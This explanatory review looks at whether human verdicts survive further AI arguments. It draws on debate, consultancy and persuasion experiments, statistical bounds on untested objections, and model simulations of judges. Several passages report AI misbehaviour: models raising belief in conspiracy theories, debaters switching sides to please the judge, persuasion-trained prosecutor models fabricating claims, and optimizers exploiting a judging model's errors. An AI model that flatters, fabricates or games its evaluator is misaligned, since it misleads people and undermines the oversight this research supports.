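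A reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to see whether the replies would reverse the direction again or mostly cancel the counterarguments' effect. This would have tested recoverability, and it would have been closer to what the AI does when it tells the engineer about the batch test in advance.

### Predicting which verdicts last

An AI can see how confident the engineer is, but confidence doesn't reliably predict whether a judgment will survive further arguments. Among Chen and colleagues' participants, the odds that a judgment would weaken were 46% lower at the highest level of initial confidence than at the lowest. In the election-fraud experiments, however, the firmest believers changed their beliefs the most. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no consistent relationship between how strongly people initially believed a conspiracy theory and how much their belief changed.

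How important a belief is to someone is a better guide to whether arguments will change it. People who said their conspiracy theory was extremely important to their worldview moved by only 5.8 points, roughly a third to a half of the average in the two studies. This fits what Velez and Liu found about core issues, though even these believers moved somewhat. An engineer who has spent a career arguing for stricter bridge standards may therefore hold on to an approval that another engineer would give up.

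Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. People who used AI often were harder to persuade, and more educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also had trouble finding traits that predicted who would rate inconsistently. To judge how firm the engineer's verdicts are, an AI would probably have to observe that engineer, since a demographic profile would help very little.

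In the conspiracy experiments, beliefs that people considered important changed less, even though they were probably false. Most of the evidence also concerns how people respond to a single conversation or message on the same day. An AI judging whether an approval will last would want to know how people respond after several conversations, or when two people argue for opposite sides, as in debate experiments.

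A measured reversal rate also depends on the arguments the researchers used. If one conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reversed about a quarter of people's conspiracy beliefs, then the best arguments could reverse at least that many. We don't know how many more they could reverse, because no experiment can try every argument. The models also keep changing. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 11.9 points. In a later study with different participants, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points. GPT-5.2 was given the same instructions but mostly argued against the theories, and it lowered belief by 14.0 points.

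## How human judges change their verdicts in AI debates

In most persuasion experiments, one AI argues for one side and nobody answers it. In a debate, the judge hears both sides before giving a verdict, which might make the verdict more likely to survive later arguments.

Early results on whether debate helps judges were mixed. In 2022, two studies found that a round or two of opposing arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, and Khan and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with language models as debaters. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and found little consistent benefit when there was no hidden text. Studies like these often compared judges who saw a debate with judges who answered the question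 directly. To count reversals, researchers need the same person's verdict before and after the debate, and two more recent experiments recorded both.

### A debate about supersonic aircraft

Carro and colleagues analyzed the decisions of 507 people recruited online. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't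 viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. They wrote each round's arguments at the same time, so neither had the last word. In the supersonic debate, one pointed out that the Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other insisted that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges read the transcript, then chose a statement and rated their confidence again. In the consultancy group, each judge instead talked with a single copy of the model. The researchers told everyone not to look anything up.

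### Reversals after debate and consultancy

Carro and colleagues report reversals as percentages of all the judges in a group, so the counts here are calculated from those percentages. Before the debate, 38 of 92 judges were right. Afterward, 4 of those 38 switched to the wrong answer, and 19 of the other 54 switched to the right one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, 18 of 41 correct judges switched to the wrong answer and 16 of 39 incorrect judges switched to the right one, so accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

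Debate corrected wrong verdicts no more often than consultancy did (35%, compared with 41%). Its advantage was that fewer judges gave up a correct verdict (11%, compared with 44%). This makes sense if people find false arguments convincing mainly when nobody answers them. A judge in a debate who hears a good case for the wrong answer also hears the case against it, as recoverability requires.

The difference between the two methods is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 24% for 4 out of 38, and about 30% to 59% for 18 out of 41. In two further groups, which read debates before going on to another task, 7 of 66 and 14 of 53 correct judges switched to the wrong answer. The second rate, 26%, is more than twice that of the main debate group, although the judges had done the same thing up to that point.

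The gain of 16 percentage points may also overstate the effect of debate. The main debate group started below 50%, so guessing again would have raised its accuracy. Across all three groups that read debates, accuracy rose less, from about 48% to 59%. There was also no control group that answered twice without reading any arguments.

The judges' general beliefs seem to have made little difference to whether a debate could correct their wrong verdicts. Of the wrong verdicts, 6 of 18 became right among judges who started with the right general belief, compared with 13 of 36 among those who started with the wrong one.

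Another 89 judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, after reading the debate about the 1970s ban, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Judges got 58% of the second questions right, compared with 51% of the first, but the difference could easily be chance. It would be useful to know whether the effect is real, because an engineer who has understood why an objection to one bridge fails should be able to deal with the same objection to another bridge.

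### Judges with strong prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less effectively than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the judges could question them. In 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 consultancy sessions, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

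The counts for both experiments, worked out from the published percentages, are:

| Experiment | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

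In the larger experiment too, debate and consultancy corrected wrong verdicts about equally often, but judges abandoned correct ones less often in debate than in consultancy.

The consultancy figures combine judges whose consultant agreed with them and those whose consultant did not, but Rahman and colleagues separate the two groups. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had the right one, the judge gave up the right answer in 71 of 140 sessions. An engineer who is right about a bridge is in a similar position when a skilled AI argues otherwise and nobody else is there to help.

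When the consultant argued for the judge's initial, correct answer, the judge still switched to the wrong one in 14 of 135 sessions. Many of these judges were probably just unsure, though some people may distrust an adviser who agrees with them. If around 10% of correct verdicts change even when the AI supports them, the 15% that judges abandoned in debates looks less alarming.

Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than skeptics. They gave up a correct verdict in 46 of 76 sessions with an opposing consultant, compared with 25 of 64 for the skeptics. It isn't clear why, though people who generally trust official sources may be more impressed by an AI that cites them.

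### Is a verdict that survives a debate more likely to be right?

In Carro and colleagues' main debate group, 34 of the 69 judges who kept their verdict were right (49%), compared with 19 of the 23 who changed it (83%). So an AI that trusted only the verdicts that survived would have trusted the less accurate ones. Judges who changed their verdict were also right more often in the two other groups that read debates, though in one of them the difference was only 56% to 53%.

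Rahman and colleagues' debates gave the opposite result, with 73% of the surviving verdicts right, compared with 63% of the changed ones. The two groups of judges differed in how often they started out right. Most judges in the supersonic group started with the wrong answer, so many of the verdicts that could survive were wrong.

In both experiments, verdicts that survived a debate were correct more often than the original verdicts as a whole, by 49% to 41% in the first and 73% to 63% in the second. In the first experiment, verdicts that survived consultancy were no more accurate than the original ones. If the engineer's approval survived a debate, an AI could therefore treat that as modest evidence that the approval was right, but the engineer's earlier record would matter more.

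### Discussion after the debate

A further round in the experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether a verdict survives more arguments. After 127 judges had read a debate and given a second verdict, they discussed the question in small groups by text chat. One of the researchers, acting as a neutral coordinator, opened the discussion and closed it after three to ten minutes. Each judge then gave a third verdict.

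Only 13 of the 127 judges changed their verdict after the discussion, 7 from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The debate had changed 28 verdicts in the same group. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. About nine in ten post-debate verdicts survived the discussion, but wrong verdicts survived almost as often as right ones (41 of 47, compared with 73 of 80).

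In another group, 105 people each discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Fifteen people changed their verdict. The group's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and its average confidence rose by five points.

The verdicts may have held because the debate had already dealt with the main objections, which would be encouraging, or because few new ones came up in the discussions. The people taking part weren't experts and couldn't look anything up, and the models had only 50 words per turn. By contrast, a colleague who had found out about the faulty reference block would have given the engineer new information.

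A 90% survival rate per round would not be very reassuring over several rounds. If each further round reversed a tenth of the verdicts still unchanged, only 59% would survive five rounds. The real reversal rate might fall as people settled, or rise if someone found a better argument. We also can't tell from the totals whether any of the 13 judges were returning to their pre-debate answer. Knowing that would give us some idea of how often people return to a verdict they have abandoned.

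All this is average-case evidence. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, in which debaters argued for fixed statements and did not search for the claims most likely to mislead a judge. The debates were also short. A judge read at most 600 words, whereas the engineer might hear objections to the bridge plan for months.

### Debaters who argue for what they don't believe

Another problem is that the statements were fixed, so one copy of Claude in each debate had to defend a statement it may well have known was false. If models argue less persuasively for things they don't believe, these experiments could underestimate how often judges can be argued out of correct verdicts.

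Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with 145 questions of morality and opinion. They first asked four language models each question several times, in different wordings, and kept only those the models answered consistently. The models then debated each other, arguing sometimes for their own view and sometimes against it. All four won more often when they argued for their own view.

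The judge in these debates was also a language model, so we can't assume that people would respond the same way. If they did, an AI that sincerely believed something false about the bridge would be a more dangerous opponent than one that experimenters had told to defend the same claim. Debaters did worse when they argued against their own view, yet a different model that compared individual arguments without knowing their origin usually rated those arguments as clearer and more relevant.

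The same experiments suggest a reason to assign debaters their positions. When the models could choose a side and were given a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them, they often switched to the side the judge would prefer. If both debaters did this, neither would argue against the judge's view.

### Judges who do their own research

The engineer could check the answer, unlike most of these judges. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who did check. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants gave a first estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the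 question online before giving a final estimate.

On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was larger when it was right. This also happened in a second wave of the study, when participants earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's explanation. An engineer checking the AI's report on the bridge might confirm the age of the steel, the model of the instrument and the date of the inspection, and each time become more confident in what the report says about the cracks.

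Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference overall. The two groups were 73% and 74% accurate, about the same as ten people who researched the original questions without seeing any AI answer.

Reading arguments for both answers may work better. In a separate study of 192 people by the same researchers, half read such arguments before they questioned a language model. They were more accurate than the others when the model's preferred answer was wrong. This comparison was not planned, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), cautions that the lack of an overall benefit applies to these simple methods and is little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

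These results and the consultancy results point to different dangers. An opponent can talk a judge out of a correct approval. But if judges choose further evidence themselves, a wrong approval may survive because they keep finding support for it. Recchia and colleagues also cite Khan and colleagues' finding that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

### Confidence and correctness

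An AI could ask the engineer how confident they are after a debate and rely only on the firmest approvals. Carro and colleagues tried this filter with their judges. Overall, 61% of verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 and 75% of those at 85 or above. So confidence helps to identify correct verdicts, but a quarter of the most confident ones were still wrong, and the strictest filter discarded almost three quarters of all verdicts.

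The researchers also put the judges into artificial groups of three and let each group vote. A simple majority was right in 45 of 72 groups after the debate. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised that to 47.

Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this match with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by always saying 50%.

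In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised judges' confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger rise than debate produced, while accuracy fell slightly. A judge may grow more confident during a conversation just because they have heard a fluent case. The AI would learn more by comparing the engineer's confidence with that of other people who had heard the same arguments.

### Confidence and survival

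There is less evidence on whether a confident verdict lasts, and most of it concerns confidence before a person hears any counterargument.

In the first of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. This was much like consultancy, except that the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the AI disagreed with a student, its odds of persuading them fell by about 11% for each additional 10 points of the student's initial confidence. At that rate, the odds of persuading someone who was 90% confident would be a little under half those for someone who was 20% confident.

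In their last conversation, each student discussed a question they had been very unsure about (average confidence 21%). The AI persuaded them 79% of the time, and it did no worse when arguing for false answers than for true ones. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones only when people had been very confident at the start.

Confidence predicted reversals less consistently for moral judgments. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people about two trolley cases and then had them read aloud a counterargument from ChatGPT. In the case about diverting the trolley, 42 people reversed their judgment, and less confident people were more likely to reverse. In the case about pushing a man off a footbridge, 48 people reversed, but confidence did not significantly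 predict who would. In both cases, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. This study had no control group either.

Rahman and colleagues provide the closest test in actual debates, because they split the judges' initial verdicts by confidence. Judges abandoned 12% of their correct initial verdicts when their confidence was below 40%, 20% when it was between 40% and 70%, and 13% when it was higher. So a judge's confidence barely predicted whether a correct verdict would survive. It was a better predictor in consultancy, where judges abandoned 41%, 36% and 27% of correct verdicts as confidence rose across the same ranges.

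In debates, judges corrected 62% of the wrong verdicts they had held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and only 33% of those held with high confidence. Confidence seems to have had a larger effect on whether judges kept wrong verdicts than on whether they kept correct ones. The percentages imply that the low-confidence group contained only 26 wrong verdicts, and the same judges took part in several debates, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. But if the pattern holds, an AI that found the engineer very confident before a debate should expect the debate to be less likely to correct an error.

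Nobody seems to have tested directly, with human judges, whether confidence *after* a debate predicts that a verdict will survive the next set of arguments, which would be the most useful finding for an AI. Carro and colleagues collected the right kind of data, since they recorded each judge's confidence after the debate and verdict after the discussion, but they compared human confidence with whether the verdicts were correct, not with whether they changed. (Among their language-model judges, those in the minority who gave way during a discussion had been slightly less confident than those who held out, at 77.8 compared with 80.8.) The two human discussion groups produced only 28 reversals in total, enough to detect a strong relationship, but a test could easily miss a moderate one.

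## From sampled counterarguments to the worst case

In debate and persuasion experiments, researchers present a set of arguments and count how many people change their verdict. An AI could test the engineer's approval of the bridge plan in much the same way, by presenting objections it has collected and counting reversals. With enough tests, it could learn how likely the engineer would be to withdraw approval after another ordinary objection, but it would learn much less about the effect of an objection chosen by an opponent.

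### What a clean record shows

Suppose the AI draws n objections at random from a large collection, such as everything that engineers have written to the city about earlier bridge plans, and none of them reverses the approval. Let p be the reversal rate, meaning the share of objections in the collection that would reverse it. The chance of getting through n tests without a reversal is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

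p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an AI tests a human's judgment against n sampled objections and none reverses it, the 95% upper bound on the reversal rate is about 3/n (3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20). If the true rate were any higher, the AI would see at least one reversal in n tests more than 95% of the time. After 300 tests without a reversal, the bound is 1%. If one of the 300 objections succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

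In medicine this is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use for complications that no patient has had yet, since a small trial with no cases doesn't rule out the risk.

The formula assumes that every test starts from the same position, so the AI can't present all 300 objections to one engineer in turn. It could instead present one objection each to 300 similar engineers, or test 300 of this engineer's approvals once each. If it tests different approvals, the 1% is an average over them. The engineer might be slightly likely to withdraw any of the approvals, or might keep nearly all of them but withdraw a few after almost any objection.

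A clean record also becomes less informative as the failure rate gets smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests in which people try to make an AI misbehave. A run of 520 tests without a failure is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. Similarly, an AI would learn almost nothing from 520 objections that failed to reverse the approval about whether one objection in a thousand would reverse it.

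### An opponent with many attempts

A reversal rate of 1% may be good enough if the engineer will hear only one more objection. But an opponent who can try many needs only one to work, and someone who tries 300 random objections at that rate has a 95% chance of finding one.

An opponent who tries K objections from the collection succeeds with a probability of at most K times the reversal rate. To show that this probability is below 1%, the AI must show that the reversal rate is below 0.01/K, which takes about 300 × K tests with no reversals. For K = 10,000, that is three million tests.

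No engineer would sit through 10,000 objections, but the opponent could test them on other people, or on a computer model of the engineer, and present only the most persuasive one. An opponent who would be satisfied with a bad decision from any engineer could also approach 10,000 of them.

The same arithmetic applies to software testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion test runs to show that a program fails at most once in a billion. It proposes proving that the program works on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If the AI could prove that 99.9% of the objections in the collection would leave the approval standing, it could test objections from the remaining 0.1%, and would need only about 3,000 tests instead of three million. But proofs about a program rely on its code, and nobody has equivalent code for the engineer's judgment.

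Another shortcut is to test the engineer's reasons separately. Suppose the engineer will withdraw approval only if objections defeat both the first instrument's readings and the second's, and tests show that each fails at most 1% of the time. Multiplying these bounds to conclude that both fail at most once in 10,000 is valid only if the failures are independent. The faulty reference block, for example, would defeat both readings at once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that when failures may depend on one another in any way, testing the parts of such a system gives no better bound than testing the whole.

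The AI can learn more from each test by using objections that overturn fragile approvals much more often than solid ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a testing procedure succeeds 90% of the time if a system is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. In the engineer's case, the equivalent would be a persuader who overturns 90% of fragile approvals and 10% of solid ones. One failed attempt by this persuader multiplies the odds that the approval is solid by nine. A persuader who could overturn 90% of both kinds would be more impressive, but a failed attempt would give the AI no evidence about which kind it had. However, the AI has to know both success rates, and even an approval it correctly classes as solid has a 10% chance of being overturned by the next attempt.

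### Kinds of objection that nobody has raised

Many objections repeat the same few ideas, so the AI could also estimate the chance that the next one is of a kind it hasn't seen. Suppose it has sorted 200 objections into kinds, and 12 of the kinds have come up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is then 12/200, or 6%.

The reason is that 12 of the 200 objections are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199. If a randomly chosen one of the 200 had arrived last, there would have been a 6% chance that it was of a new kind. Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma code, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

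With only 200 objections, the estimate comes with a weak guarantee. A result by McAllester and Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes, says that with 95% confidence the error after N observations is at most

1/N + 2.42·√(ln 80 / N).

For N = 200 this is about 36 percentage points, so the true chance of a new kind could be as high as 42%. The formula has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error is usually much smaller. Still, using the formula to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point would take more than 250,000 objections.

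Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a tighter bound on the probability that the next test of an AI system will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can check the bound after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary bound would be unreliable if used this way, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a low value by luck. They tried the method on records of AI coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of producing a new kind of failure.

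The method requires the new sessions to come from the same distribution as the old ones, or from one that differs in a known way. Li and colleagues say the problem would be "hopeless" if the underlying rates could change arbitrarily, because past observations would carry no information about the next one. Objections to bridge plans might change overnight if a bridge collapsed in another city, and they would also change if an opponent started choosing them.

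The estimate also depends on how the AI sorts objections. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate kinds raises the estimate, because it increases the number of kinds seen once. Sorting too broadly lowers it. If "the measurements are wrong" counts as one kind, the objection about the reference block doesn't count as new, because the engineer has already heard that the first instrument was miscalibrated. But the AI's reply about the second instrument answers only the miscalibration objection, not the one about the block.

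To predict survival, it would make more sense to sort objections by the replies that answer them. Li and colleagues let developers count a failure as new if their existing fixes would not have prevented it. The AI could likewise count an objection as new if none of its prepared replies answers it. Even then, 6% would be the chance of a new kind of objection, not the chance of a reversal. Many new objections would not change the person's judgment, and a familiar one might change it because someone put it better.

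### A few points cover most arguments

Researchers have found that people's arguments on public controversies are quite repetitive. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, asked a professional debater to write up to seven key points for each side of 28 controversies, such as whether to ban homeschooling. The debater had ten minutes per side and didn't see the arguments that members of the public had written. Crowd workers then tried to match 6,568 of those arguments to the key points.

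The workers matched 72.5% of the arguments to at least one key point, couldn't agree on a match for 22.8%, and found no match for 4.7%. The sixth and seventh points on each list added little. If anything, the debater listed too many points, since 135 of the 378 matched fewer than three arguments each.

An AI that prepared replies to a dozen points could therefore be ready for most of the arguments the engineer is likely to hear. But the arguments studied were short and about familiar subjects, and the researchers had removed the low-quality ones. Technical objections to a particular bridge may be more varied. A match also shows only that an argument shares a general theme with a key point. Someone who says that parents are unqualified to teach might be repeating a common claim, or might have a new study that nobody has answered.

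Not all the unmatched arguments were strange. One opposed human cloning on the ground that the world is already overpopulated. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) warns that a later method, which discards unmatched arguments, may lose minority opinions. *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) includes a scoring guide for judging whether unmatched arguments reveal gaps in the list. Leaving out 5% of arguments does little harm to a summary, but it is a serious omission when testing whether a judgment would survive further arguments, because an opponent can choose every argument from that 5%.

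### Whether a model can stand in for the judge

Nobody could find enough engineers for three million tests, but an AI could use a language model to simulate the engineer. Each test can start the model from the same position, with no memory of earlier objections. Several studies from 2026 examined whether models' positions change the way people's do.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then simulated each person, using that person's initial opinion, personality and background. Five of the six showed no clear overall bias, but the models made large errors about individuals, averaging between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point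 scale, depending on the model.

People kept their original opinion more often than the models predicted, but when they did change it, they moved further. A model with this bias could get the average shift about right and still misjudge the number of reversals. The models' rankings of how convincing people would find each comment were also almost unrelated to people's own rankings, with correlations all between −0.04 and 0.02. An AI that used such a model to look for the objection most likely to change someone's mind would be choosing almost at random.

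The simulations were much worse when the models also had to guess the initial opinions, which suggests that an AI should at least ask the engineer for an opinion before simulating anything. Information about personality and background made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift" over several rounds. The second round starts from the simulated result of the first, which is already partly wrong, so errors may build up. That would be a problem for testing whether a judgment survives, because the test covers whole sequences of arguments.

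Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that changed their view. They showed eight models 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. The models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People were more likely to change their view when a reply brought in new material, but the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. A model might therefore underrate objections like the one that overturned the engineer's second approval, since that objection brought up a reference block nobody had mentioned before. Averaging several models may not help much, because their judgments agreed with one another considerably more than with people's.

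The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the author of the post, it wrongly predicted a change of view in 37.6% of cases and missed a real one in 8.0%. When it predicted the author's response as an outside observer, the figures were 8.6% and 38.2%. An AI could therefore judge the same approval fragile or solid depending on how it phrased the request. Both studies included models that are no longer the best available, though Pohl and colleagues found that newer models didn't always do better.

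A more structured simulation may be more realistic. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a simulated person with an explicit network of related beliefs. Each argument changes the probabilities of some of these beliefs, and the changes spread through the network. Another model graded how human the conversations seemed, giving this simulation 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model about 65. But a simulation can resemble people in general without predicting what one engineer will do. Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of simulation affected which persuaders seemed most effective.

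Making the simulated engineer a perfect reasoner wouldn't solve the problem. In experiments reported in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 model both persuaded people in ways that would have failed against a rational bot with the same information. Even if an approval survived every argument in a simulation like this, the real engineer might still withdraw it because of an argument that shouldn't have persuaded them.

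Models that act as judges are easy to sway. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic, mostly using borderline cases. After one challenge from a persuader model that adapted to the conversation, about 80% of verdicts were unchanged, and after ten challenges about half were. Around 70% of the changes were away from the correct answer. The study had no human comparison group, so we don't know whether people would have changed their verdicts less often.

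In the same study, verdicts were more likely to change on items where the nine models had disagreed at the start. If the same is true of people, the AI could ask a few other engineers about the bridge before testing any objections, and treat disagreement among them as a reason for caution.

Simulation therefore seems more useful for suggesting objections to try on real people than for replacing those people. If, for one objection in a thousand, a model wrongly predicts that the engineer would stand firm, three million simulations in which the engineer stands firm could include about 3,000 objections that would have changed the real engineer's mind. Running more simulations wouldn't reduce that error rate.

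### The argument against worst-case assurance

These difficulties add up to a general argument:

1. A verdict survives only if no sequence of allowed arguments reverses it.
2. There are too many allowed arguments to test them all.
3. The judge's responses to tested arguments don't reveal how the judge would respond to the untested ones.
4. If some argument would reverse the verdict, an opponent who searches for it is likely to find it.

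The first three claims imply that testing can't establish that a judgment would survive further arguments. This matters in practice because opponents search for weaknesses. If nobody were searching, an approval with one rare weakness might last for decades.

### Truthfulness and the choice of allowed arguments

By definition, an approval survives only if it withstands every allowed argument, but people can choose which arguments to allow. An approval doesn't need to withstand arguments that nobody could find. A bank knows that some short string of characters would open a customer's account, and relies on thieves not finding it. Similarly, the AI could try to show only that the approval would survive any argument an opponent could find with a realistic amount of effort.

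The city could also forbid false statements, which might weaken an opponent considerably, judging by an experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal cases from London's Old Bailey, with another model as the juror. They rewarded the prosecutors almost entirely for how far they moved the juror's belief toward conviction. The prosecutors became much more persuasive, and with a skeptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

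Truthful arguments can be persuasive too. Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. True statements can mislead people, as they did in the Grabit case and the conspiracy experiments.

Somebody also has to enforce the rule. Wei and colleagues could count fabrications because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, but an objection to the bridge plan might cite anything. The opposing AI may not be able to help check its own claims. As training went on, the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study produced more obvious fabrications and became worse at recognizing them. Combining guidance on honest persuasion with penalties for dishonest tactics gave the best results, but the researchers describe the trade-off between honesty and persuasiveness as difficult.

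### Limits on length and format

Limiting the length of arguments makes their number finite, but rarely small enough to test them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ different 20-word messages. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but if even one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, that would leave 10²⁰ to test.

Restricting the format of arguments is much more powerful. Suppose the city accepts objections only on a form with ten yes-or-no boxes. The form can be filled in 1,024 ways, and with enough similar engineers the AI could test every one. Testing can then give worst-case assurance, at least in principle, so this is the best objection to the claim that there are too many arguments to test. Restricting the format works for the same reason as the closed lists in formal argumentation.

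The number grows quickly again if the engineer can receive more than one form, since there are over a million ordered pairs of forms. The guarantee also no longer applies if somebody gets around the restriction, for example by telephoning the engineer. A bigger problem is that the form, like a refusal to read strangers' letters, keeps out any good objection that its designers hadn't thought of.

### Inferring responses to untested arguments

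Tested responses provide some evidence about untested ones, so the claim that they provide none is false if taken literally. An objection that fails in English will probably fail in French. People respond in fairly regular ways, and science depends on generalizing from observed cases to unobserved ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that were too rare to show up in ordinary tests. They asked language models for dangerous information, such as how to make certain chemicals. A request that a model refuses once may still have a small probability of succeeding, so they measured this probability for each request. They then rescaled the ten highest probabilities, fitted a straight line through them, and extended the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast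 the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

An AI could try something similar by recording the engineer's confidence as well as verdicts. Suppose 1,000 objections cause no reversals, but the ten most damaging ones lower the engineer's confidence from 95% to between 75% and 85%. The AI could extrapolate from these drops to estimate how far the worst of 100,000 objections would lower it. This would need far fewer tests than the 3/n bound requires, provided human confidence follows an equally regular pattern.

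The forecast would still cover only more objections of the same sort. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and in their misuse tests the adversaries don't adapt to the model's responses. Their method makes average-case assurance easier to get but doesn't provide worst-case assurance.

To cover every argument, the AI would need a rule without exceptions, for example that similar arguments always have similar effects. But "the reference block was faulty" and "the reference block was not faulty" differ by one word and should have opposite effects on the engineer. A rule based on meaning would avoid this problem, but people also respond to things that shouldn't matter. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports experiments in which people chose which of two nearly identical versions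 of a picture looked more like, for example, a cat. Small changes designed to mislead computers also biased people's choices. A forced choice between two pictures is very different from a considered approval, but the result makes it harder to assume that differences too small to notice have no effect.

If the AI knew exactly how the engineer decides, it wouldn't need such a rule. So the claim that untested responses can't be inferred is strongest when the AI has only a record of past reactions.

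### Searching for the exception

A rare exception is much more dangerous if someone is looking for it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly revise their work to raise their score from a judging model. It concludes that they converge on whatever the judge rewards and tend to exploit its errors, because points are easiest to gain there. In one case the score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the system had adopted phrasing that the judge scored highly.

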